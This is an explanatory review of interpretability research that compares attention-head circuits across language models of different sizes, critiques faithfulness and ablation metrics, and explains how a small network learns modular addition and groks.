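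The two studies chose heads and measured their effects differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers were important in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues chose heads by their direct effect on the output and checked that they copy names. Xu chose them by attention alone, and heads that suppress a name can attend to it just as strongly as heads that copy it, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. A selection that mixes the two kinds could easily show no benefit. Tigges and colleagues also measured direct effects, while Xu measured the change in the final answer, which includes the responses of later components. Name movers may therefore write the answer in Pythia even if the model can still produce it without them. These differences in method don't as easily explain why the models in Xu's table differ from one another,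 since all three went through the same procedure.

Xu tested only one training run of each model, so a second Pythia 1B might rely on different heads from the first. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the name task, preferring the right name on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, and later work with the same model agrees much better with their figure than with Xu's, so something in Xu's set-up probably put GPT-2 small at a disadvantage. The three larger models clearly solved the prompts, so this problem doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but that comparison still needs to be repeated independently.

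### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that how hard a model is to explain depends more on the design of its attention heads than on its size. The paper disputes the view that the largest models should be the hardest to explain if circuits gain components as models grow.

In the standard design, every attention head has its own queries, keys (the vectors at earlier positions that it matches against a query) and values (what it copies from those positions). Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, has 14 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so seven query heads share each key-value head. The ratio is six to one in the 1.5-billion version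 and seven to one in the 7-billion version.

Venkatesh compared these three models with three from the Pythia family, which uses the standard design. The tasks were choosing a name, continuing a repeated pattern of random tokens, and completing facts such as "The capital of France is". For each model and task, Venkatesh switched off heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the performance. Venkatesh did this twice for facts, once with all the facts the model knew and once with only those that all three models in its family knew.

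| Model | Names | Induction | Facts known to the model | Facts known to its whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the families is large, and within Qwen2.5 it barely depends on model size. Venkatesh infers that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into one or a few heads, which would make current models easier to inspect.

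However, the counts in the two halves of the table may not be comparable. Venkatesh notes that ablating one key-value head disrupts every query head that shares it, so one ablation in Qwen2.5 can affect as many query heads as six or seven in Pythia. If each ablation in the induction column switches off a different key-value head, the three Qwen2.5 models lose 14, 36 and 42 query heads, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models, and the advantage mostly disappears. A fairer test would switch off Pythia's heads in groups of the same size.

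A further doubt is that, in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the head that matters most for both names and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. One key-value head there serves half of the layer's query heads in the 1.5-billion model and a quarter in the 7-billion model. Every later layer builds on this layer's output, so damaging it might impair almost anything the model does. In Xu's experiments, removing five randomly chosen heads from layer 0 of OLMo 1B lowered its accuracy at continuing sequences such as the days of the week by an average of 57.5 percentage points, from 80.5%. Venkatesh's control for the name task was to remove a randomly chosen head in a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that removing just any head doesn't break the model, but the first layer might still be needed for everything. Settling that would require removing the same layer-0 head and testing the model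 on unrelated text.

Removing the most important head made two of the Qwen2.5 models prefer the wrong name. General damage could explain this, because "John" occurs twice in the prompt and a model that can no longer exclude repeated names could easily favor the more frequent one. GPT-2 small also reversed its preference when Wang and colleagues removed its first MLP layer, and they did not conclude that the name circuit was located there. The smallest Qwen2.5 model provides better evidence for concentration. Its most important head for names is in the last layer, where an ablation can't disrupt any later attention, and removing it lowered the logit difference from 0.389 to −0.146.

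These logit differences were very small to begin with, ranging from 0.29 to 1.37 across the six models, or odds of about 1.3 to 1 to 4 to 1 in favour of the right name. Xu measured a difference of 4.00 in Pythia 1B, or about 55 to 1, on other prompts. In Pythia 1.4B, the difference had to fall by only a third of a logit for 80% of the performance to be lost. Low counts in the names column may therefore reflect a weak preference that is easy to disrupt.

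The results for facts don't divide neatly by design either. Pythia 6.9B needed only 4 ablations on the facts it knew but 93 on the easier shared facts, so a model with standard attention can also depend on very few heads. Pythia 160M needed 135, which is nearly all of its 144 heads. This suggests that attention heads are a poor unit for explaining how the model recalls facts, rather than that its circuit is unusually wide.

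Venkatesh also describes a sudden change in Qwen2.5 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, above which factual recall depends entirely on layer 0. The number of ablations needed in the smallest model is eight in the paper's text but one in its table. The paper also attributes the same drops in accuracy, 97.2% and 92.8%, to removing a single key-value head in one place and to removing all of layer 0 in another. Accuracy fell by only 36.4% in the smallest model, so it does seem to differ from the larger two. But with only three sizes, the evidence for a threshold is weak.

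The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as well as in attention. Venkatesh accepts that only matched models, trained with and without grouped queries, could isolate the cause. The fact prompts differed too, since Qwen2.5 got questions and answers while Pythia got sentences to complete. The experiments do establish that a single ablation can disable these Qwen2.5 models on several tasks, which makes them easier to break. But finding a component whose ablation breaks every task does not help explain how the model chooses a name.

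### Induction heads at different sizes

Induction heads have been found more consistently across model sizes than the full name circuit. Olsson and colleagues reported that they form after roughly 2 to 5 billion training tokens at every model size they studied. Tigges and colleagues saw them appear soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models. Xu identified them in all three of the billion-parameter models tested. In Venkatesh's tests, the two larger Pythia models and all three Qwen2.5 models could continue repeated random patterns.

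The exception was Pythia 160M, which scored far below chance on the repeated patterns. Venkatesh concluded that it had no working induction heads, but Tigges and colleagues found induction heads contributing to its name circuit. A score far below chance means that the model gave high probability to a different answer, so the short artificial prompts may not have triggered the heads.

Induction heads contribute less consistently to choosing names. They help to detect the repeated name in GPT-2 small and in the Pythia circuits, yet removing them reduced the performance of Xu's models by at most 3 percentage points. Other heads that detect repetition could account for this, but nobody has tested that in these models. There is therefore much stronger evidence that induction heads exist in larger models than that they play the same role in those models' circuits.

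### Multiple-choice letters in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, which is much larger than these models. They tested whether the methods that had worked on GPT-2 small would still work at this scale. Instead of looking for the name circuit, they chose a task that small models can't do.

The task came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 16,000 exam questions with four possible answers, labelled A to D. The model has to give the letter of the right answer, so it must both know the answer and connect it with its letter. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as chance, but scored 32% when the team instead compared the probabilities it gave to the answer texts. The 70-billion version scored 68% by letter and 65% by answer text. So the smaller model had some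 of the knowledge but apparently couldn't turn it into a letter. Even when the question was just which of four options matched a given word, only the largest model beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues think this is more because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text than because the task is inherently hard. They studied only how the model finds the letter, not how it knows the answer, using six topics on which it did well.

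To avoid patching each of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers in turn, the team started with direct effects. One run of the model is enough to calculate what every component adds to the logits:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U f$$

Here *f* is the component's output, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and RMS is the size of the final stream, which the model divides by at the end. For each component, they subtracted its average contribution to all four letters from its contribution to the correct letter. This leaves out components that only raise the scores of letters in general. Over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the positive direct effect.

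They then tested these components by activation patching, replacing the outputs of all 45 with those from a question that had a different right answer. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question, so less than 1% of the components were enough to carry the choice of letter to the output.

The 32 heads fell into rough groups by attention pattern. Some attended to all four letters about equally, and others attended mostly to one particular letter, whatever the answer was. Another group, late in the network, seemed to amplify information already present. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attended from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raised that letter's logit.

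The correct letter heads attend to the letters rather than the text of the answers. This rules out one obvious mechanism, in which the model copies each letter into the text of the answer that follows it, finds the right text and reads the letter from there, much as an induction head finds what followed an earlier word. Information in this kind of transformer can only move forwards, so the position of "B" can't contain anything about the text of answer B, which comes later. The heads most likely receive the choice of answer from elsewhere and use it to find the matching letter.

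Path patching traced the choice to head 18 in layer 24 and two similar heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "content gatherers". Head 18 has only a small direct effect on the output but a very large total effect. It attends to the end of the right answer's text and passes information to the correct letter heads, which use it to form their queries. Many MLP layers strengthen the signal identifying each letter at its own position, and the correct letter heads copy that signal. The team did not establish how the content gatherers identify the right answer.

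### What the correct letter heads respond to

To study what the queries and keys of the correct letter heads represent, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted their averages and looked for the directions in which they varied most. Three directions captured about 65 to 80% of the variation. When the team rebuilt the heads' attention from these three alone, the heads performed just as well as before on ordinary questions.

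In this small space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query on each question pointed towards the cluster for the right letter. Any four distinct points normally span three dimensions once their average is removed, so the compression doesn't show whether the heads represent the letters themselves or something more general, such as "second item in a list".

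To find out, the team changed the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence or using different separators between the answers made no significant difference. But when the team replaced A to D with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, a measure of how little probability the model gives to the right answer. The new keys and queries still pointed roughly the same way as the old ones but were closer to the average, which produces weaker attention. So the heads appear to respond partly to an item's place in the list and partly to the particular letters A to D. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

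The team also described the head in a few lines of code that find the number of the right item, find the position with that number, and raise the score of the token there. They concede that the code is only a first approximation. It implies that the choice of labels doesn't matter, but the experiments showed that it does, so predictions based on the code could easily be wrong about Chinchilla's behaviour with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

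Other results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. On questions where B was right, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect when patched individually, and Lieberum and colleagues say they don't know why. Patching of this kind also finds only a cross-section of the circuit and can miss the steps before it, because restoring one complete set of intermediate results is enough to restore the answer.

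The study's tools worked at 70 billion parameters. They reduced 5,200 components to 45, and an intervention confirmed the selection. Explaining what the components do was less successful, since the account of the most closely studied heads held for one set of labels and failed in part for another. The smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do the task, so this result can't be compared with one from a smaller version. The difficulty may not be specific to large models, since the published circuit for GPT-2 small also fails to describe what that model does when both names repeat.

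More recent work with a 70-billion-parameter model does little to close this gap. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports applying an automated method to models from GPT-2 small to Llama-70B. The extracted circuits leave out attention heads, so they can't show whether Llama has name movers or correct letter heads. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is partly circular because it relies on ablation. Their abstract and introduction also give different ranges for how well circuits transfer between models.

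### Self-repair beyond GPT-2 small

The unexpected total effects in Chinchilla could come from self-repair like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suspected this for the B answers. For the two strongest components, they suggested that later parts of the model might be reducing logits that had grown too large.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), also at Google DeepMind, switched off whole attention layers while language models recalled facts, and found that another layer would then compensate. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely next word. This can hide part of the damage from an ablation, as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small.

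McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages a network to develop backups by switching off random parts of it during training. Self-repair must therefore have some cause other than dropout. The compensation was also fairly local, as removing one layer usually affected only a few later ones.

In the Pythia models, self-repair might also explain why performance stays level while individual heads gain and lose their roles during training. Tigges and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it.

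Xu's results for Pythia 1B do point to a backup. Removing the name mover candidates raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing the S-inhibition candidates lowered it by 33. If the two groups worked independently, removing both should have lowered accuracy by about 26 points. Instead, accuracy fell by 53 points and the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model favoured the wrong name. Removing each group only separately would have made the name mover candidates look useless or even harmful.

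## How far circuit evidence identifies a mechanism

The main evidence for a circuit is usually its faithfulness, but other sets of components might pass the same test, and a circuit that passes may leave out part of what the model does. Judging whether a larger model has the same circuit as GPT-2 small therefore depends on how well faithfulness tests identify the mechanism in a single model.

### Two paths to one answer

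Take a made-up network that chooses between "Mary" and "John". Path P tracks where the repeated name stands, and path Q tracks which name it is. Each path outputs +1 if its evidence favours "Mary" and −1 if it favours "John". The network adds the two outputs and cuts the total off at 1 in either direction:

$$y = \max(-1, \min(1,\, p + q))$$

On ordinary prompts, P and Q give the same output. If "Mary" is the right answer on half of these prompts, each path's average output is 0. Keeping P and replacing Q's output with its average therefore gives 1 + 0 = 1 on a "Mary" prompt, the same as the whole network. Keeping Q and averaging P works just as well. Both circuits are perfectly faithful and they share no components, yet the network uses both paths. A search that discards whatever it can remove without changing the output will keep whichever path it tests last.

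Now suppose the experimenter replaces Q's output with its output on a "John" prompt. The total becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so the faithfulness of the P circuit falls from 100% to zero, although neither the network nor the circuit has changed. To tell the accounts apart, the experimenter needs a prompt on which the paths conflict:

| What runs | Ordinary prompt (p = 1, q = 1) | Conflicting prompt (p = 1, q = −1) |
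|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 |
| P, with Q at its average | 1 | 1 |
| Q, with P at its average | 1 | −1 |

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Published circuits show the same sensitivity. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation, including whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along certain connections, what to replace it with, and whether to do this at every token position. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same set of choices.

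Miller and colleagues' main example is the name circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues described it as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they obtained their score of 87% by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This result is awkward because this version of the test matches the original claim most closely. The score tended to be lower when they replaced outputs with those from a three-name prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated every position.

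The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio of circuit to model. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. One likely reason is that some prompts have a tiny denominator. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

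Different kinds of ablation can identify different circuits even when the program a network runs is fully known. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler writes from a known program. One program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In that network, the only useful information one connection gives an attention head is the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so swapping in activations from another prompt changes nothing that matters, and the connection looks unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroys the position information, so the connection looks essential. Both circuits are defensible, depending on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. For the name task, zero ablation would likewise include in the circuit whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, which mean ablation over similar sentences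 would leave out.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

A high score also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six circuits:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is knocked out, the remaining performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
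- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the experimenters had added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
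| Choosing a name, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is harsh because it counts how often the circuit or the full model scores higher and ignores by how much, so a circuit that falls slightly short on nearly every prompt fails. The minimality result is more informative about the name circuit. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on faithfulness, and about 50% for the circuit that chooses a later year. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when no difference is detected, but the team did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

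The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out the same number of connections from the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues had therefore found parts that matter a great deal for the task, although their list was incomplete and included some unnecessary parts.

### Different circuits that do the same work

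In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks trained on simple logical functions and found several circuits that reproduced the same network without error. A single circuit also allowed several valid interpretations.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a sequence of unrelated words. After reading A B C D, some filler, and then A B C again, a model should produce D. The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. For each model and condition, they ran an automatic search on three separate samples of text, which gave 75 circuits. The search drops each connection whose corruption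 barely changes the output.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches for the same condition. Yet across the five models, circuits did about as well on another sample's test prompts as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the part common to all five conditions.

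Lenient scoring can hide this variation. When many studies score a circuit, they include every outgoing connection of its components, even connections that the search rejected. In the largest model, including them raised the accuracy of the part common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect different mechanisms where they exist. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the method detected the difference. That makes the main result more credible, but equal accuracy on copying prompts can't prove that two circuits work in the same way, as paths P and Q show. The team therefore moved internal states between prompts from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time. This suggests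 that the models represent the answer in the same format across bands, though a state that already holds the answer would give this result however the model had reached it.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and reported that the resulting circuits were not functionally equivalent. Changing the sample of prompts may matter less than changing the method. Whether a circuit is unique may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

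### Consistent across examples or specific to a task

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, it should recur across examples of that task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks included choosing names, addition and exam-style questions.

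Li and Subramani used an automatic method to estimate which 10% of the attention heads and MLP layers mattered most for each of 1,000 examples per task. They defined a task's circuit as the components in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons.

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit covered by the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
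| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, since ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much, on average, as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits, so using features didn't remove the trade-off between consistency and specificity.

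The component circuits overlapped because they shared MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Addition was a partial exception. Across the models, ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

The search method affected which components were in the circuit even more than the task did. Li and Subramani ran a second method and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of those methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

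These circuits were extracted automatically from a fixed share of each model, so the findings may not apply equally to circuits that researchers trace by hand. The name circuit in GPT-2 small, for example, leaves out the MLP layers that caused most of the overlap here. Low specificity doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, because several tasks may need the same copying operation. Overlap can't establish a shared algorithm either. GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for names and colours, but those heads might do the same job in both tasks, or they might be needed for almost any text.

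### When the investigator already knows the answer

Researchers have started using language models to analyze circuits, and they often evaluate these systems by whether they rediscover published results. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such a system on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Given the components of a known circuit, the system designs and runs experiments on each one and explains what that component does. On six published circuits, its explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts.

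The team then asked Claude to describe the name circuit without running any experiments. It listed all 16 heads that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the name mover, S-inhibition, induction, duplicate token and previous token classes, and gave their roles, but wrongly added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token class. Rediscovering this circuit is therefore poor evidence that a system can do interpretability research. The problem is easy to miss because, during the experiments, Claude never said that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made errors in its explanations.

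Claude used the experimental results at least in part, rather than relying only on its memory of the paper. When Haklay and colleagues blended those results with randomly shuffled ones, accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled part exceeded 70%, which would not have happened if Claude were simply reciting the paper. With a smaller shuffled part, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude had memorized the answer or because it could still detect the pattern in the results.

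A language model can guess how a circuit works even without recalling a particular paper. Claude, for example, proposed a plausible algorithm for a circuit that a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model uses to track which object is in which box. An automated search for name movers in a new model could go wrong in the same way, by assigning roles based on the literature. A fairer test would use an unpublished circuit, or a network built so that the familiar explanation is false.

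### What counts as finding a circuit again

Researchers can agree on what jobs the parts of a model do but disagree about which parts do them. Haklay and colleagues tested function more directly by swapping weights between pairs of heads, which should barely change the model's predictions if both heads do the same job. They scored groups of heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores when the heads in a group resembled each other more than they resembled heads outside it. Wang and colleagues' classes of heads scored 0.21 in GPT-2 small, compared with −0.28 for random groups. Tigges and colleagues' classes scored 0.10 in Pythia 160M, compared with −0.24 for random groups. The classes therefore reflect real similarities in both models, though less clearly in Pythia.

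Individual labels still need checking. Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 in Pythia 160M a previous token head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Circuit comparisons are also more useful when differences between circuits correspond to differences in behaviour. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) ranked the connections in Gemma 2 2B by importance for 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in the number of digits in each operand. The rankings for problems with a longer first number differed from those for problems with a longer second number. In some cases, swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. This is a correlation, but it links the difference in circuits to a difference in performance that can be measured without looking inside the model.

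Correct predictions about new prompts are even stronger evidence, because rival explanations can make the same predictions for every prompt used to find the circuit. In GPT-2 small, testing prompts that repeated both names revealed more about the limits of the published rule than another faithfulness score on the standard sentences would have.

In larger models, whether the same heads appear is therefore only weak evidence of whether or not a circuit has reappeared. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing how much repeated searches of the same model disagree and how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. The strongest part of the Pythia replication by Tigges and colleagues is the recurring sequence of steps, because their counts of components depend more on the search method and on the 80% performance threshold they chose.

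Xu's finding that different heads matter in different models is harder to dismiss, because it is based on the effects of removing heads rather than on overlap. But backup components can hide the effect of a removal. To tell a missing mechanism from a redundant one, researchers would need to ablate components jointly and test prompts on which the candidate mechanisms produce different answers.

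## How a one-layer network learns to add on a circle

Some of these difficulties are smaller in a network that only adds. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Researchers can check an explanation on all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, which they can't do for the sentences GPT-2 small might read.

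### A late jump in accuracy

The network's one layer has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. It receives two numbers and an equals sign, and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the questions, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. They also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights, so weights stay large only if they help with the training questions.

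The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs), its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had first reported this pattern and named it grokking. The networks in that paper could go from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen examples long after they had fitted the training set, and smaller training sets required more training.

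Judging by its outputs, the network seems to learn the rule suddenly. To check whether it does, Nanda and colleagues first had to work out which rule it had learned.

### Addition as rotation

Imagine the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 spaced evenly around a clock face. Adding two numbers modulo *p* is then the same as adding their angles. The network does this on several clock faces at once. Each has its own frequency *k*, which means that going from one number to the next covers *k*/*p* of a full turn. With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the algorithm has three steps:

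1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, represents *a* by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ at a few frequencies, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the two angles, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

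$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

3. The output weights score each candidate answer *c* by how closely its angle matches that sum, and add up the scores for all the frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. (The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4. The total is 9, which wraps round to 2. On the clock face with *k* = 1, the angles are 5/7 and 4/7 of a turn, which add up to one full turn and 2/7 of another, the position of 2. The candidates score as follows:

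| Frequencies | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1, 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2, 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its neighbours score almost as high. Each added frequency also scores the right answer highest, while the scores for wrong answers partly cancel, so the lead grows. The extra frequencies matter even more modulo 113. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two frequencies rules it out.

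The second step is the difficult one, because it requires multiplication. An attention head can multiply because it scales what it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input numbers. In two of the four heads, both vary as waves of the same frequency, so their outputs contain the products the algorithm needs. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns that cancel out, and together they only make the embeddings larger. Each multiplying head covers one frequency, so the MLP layer presumably computes the products for the rest.

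### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues found the waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a sizeable component in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Along each of these directions, the cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP activations.

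The weights therefore contain the components we would expect if the network used this algorithm. To test whether the network relies on them, the team replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which is close to zero when the network assigns the right answer a probability near 1. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
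|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted waves of one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |

Removing what the algorithm uses makes the network worse than uniform guessing, and removing almost everything else improves it. In the name task, a circuit that outperformed the full model was hard to interpret because the result depended on which inputs the experimenters had ablated. The improvement is easier to explain here because the question has one right answer, the test covers the whole range of inputs, and what the ablation removes behaves like noise. The algorithm still doesn't describe everything in the network. The remaining 79 neurons fit a single frequency less well, and a weighted sum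 of the five cosines leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained.

### Why the jump is not a sudden discovery

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them at earlier points in training, and they defined two progress measures to do so. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it measures how well the circular algorithm would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network does by memorisation.

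The network memorises until about epoch 1,400. Excluded loss falls along with training loss, and restricted loss stays high. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, which the paper calls circuit formation, training and test loss hardly change. But excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly uses the circular algorithm for questions it had already memorised. Restricted loss and the total size of the weights begin to fall. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, during cleanup, the weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops.

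The algorithm was therefore largely in place well before the jump. Test accuracy stayed low because the part of the network that had memorised the training examples added noise to the answers on unseen questions. When the team deleted everything but the five frequencies from the partly trained network, its accuracy improved, so it could already have generalised without the noise. The jump comes when weight decay removes that noise.

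Weight decay favours the circular algorithm because memorising takes more weight for every additional training question, while the algorithm takes the same amount for any number of questions. Nanda and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than a proof, but several of their experiments support it. Without weight decay, the network never generalised and excluded loss never rose, so the network seems not to have formed the circuit. The network generalised immediately when the training set contained at least 60% of the questions, and failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs when it contained 20% or less. For addition modulo 53, which has fewer questions to memorise, the usual amount of weight decay did not make the network generalise, but five times that amount did.

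A network can also gain an ability suddenly without a delay between memorising and generalising. In another experiment, the team trained a two-layer network to continue repeated sequences. When every sequence was new, induction heads formed abruptly, but training and test loss fell together. A delay appeared only when the team trained the network repeatedly on the same 512 examples.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also link the delay to the size of the weights. They found that training loss stays low once the weights are large enough, but test loss is typically low only within a middle range, so a network with weights above that range can fit its training data and still fail on new examples. With this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. The delay therefore depends on how a network is trained and is not unique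 to modular addition.

Calculating the two progress measures requires the frequencies of the finished network, and the measures do not predict when the jump will come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points. All four networks used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, but the frequencies differed between networks. The researchers got similar results with other amounts of training data, other moduli and two-layer networks.

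Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks that arrange numbers in a circle can use different algorithms to add them. They call the method of adding angles the clock. They also trained a network to add modulo 59 in which every head had to give all positions equal attention, so that the heads could not multiply. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two embeddings to get the point halfway between them. Pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify the line. The regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza, which gave the method its name.

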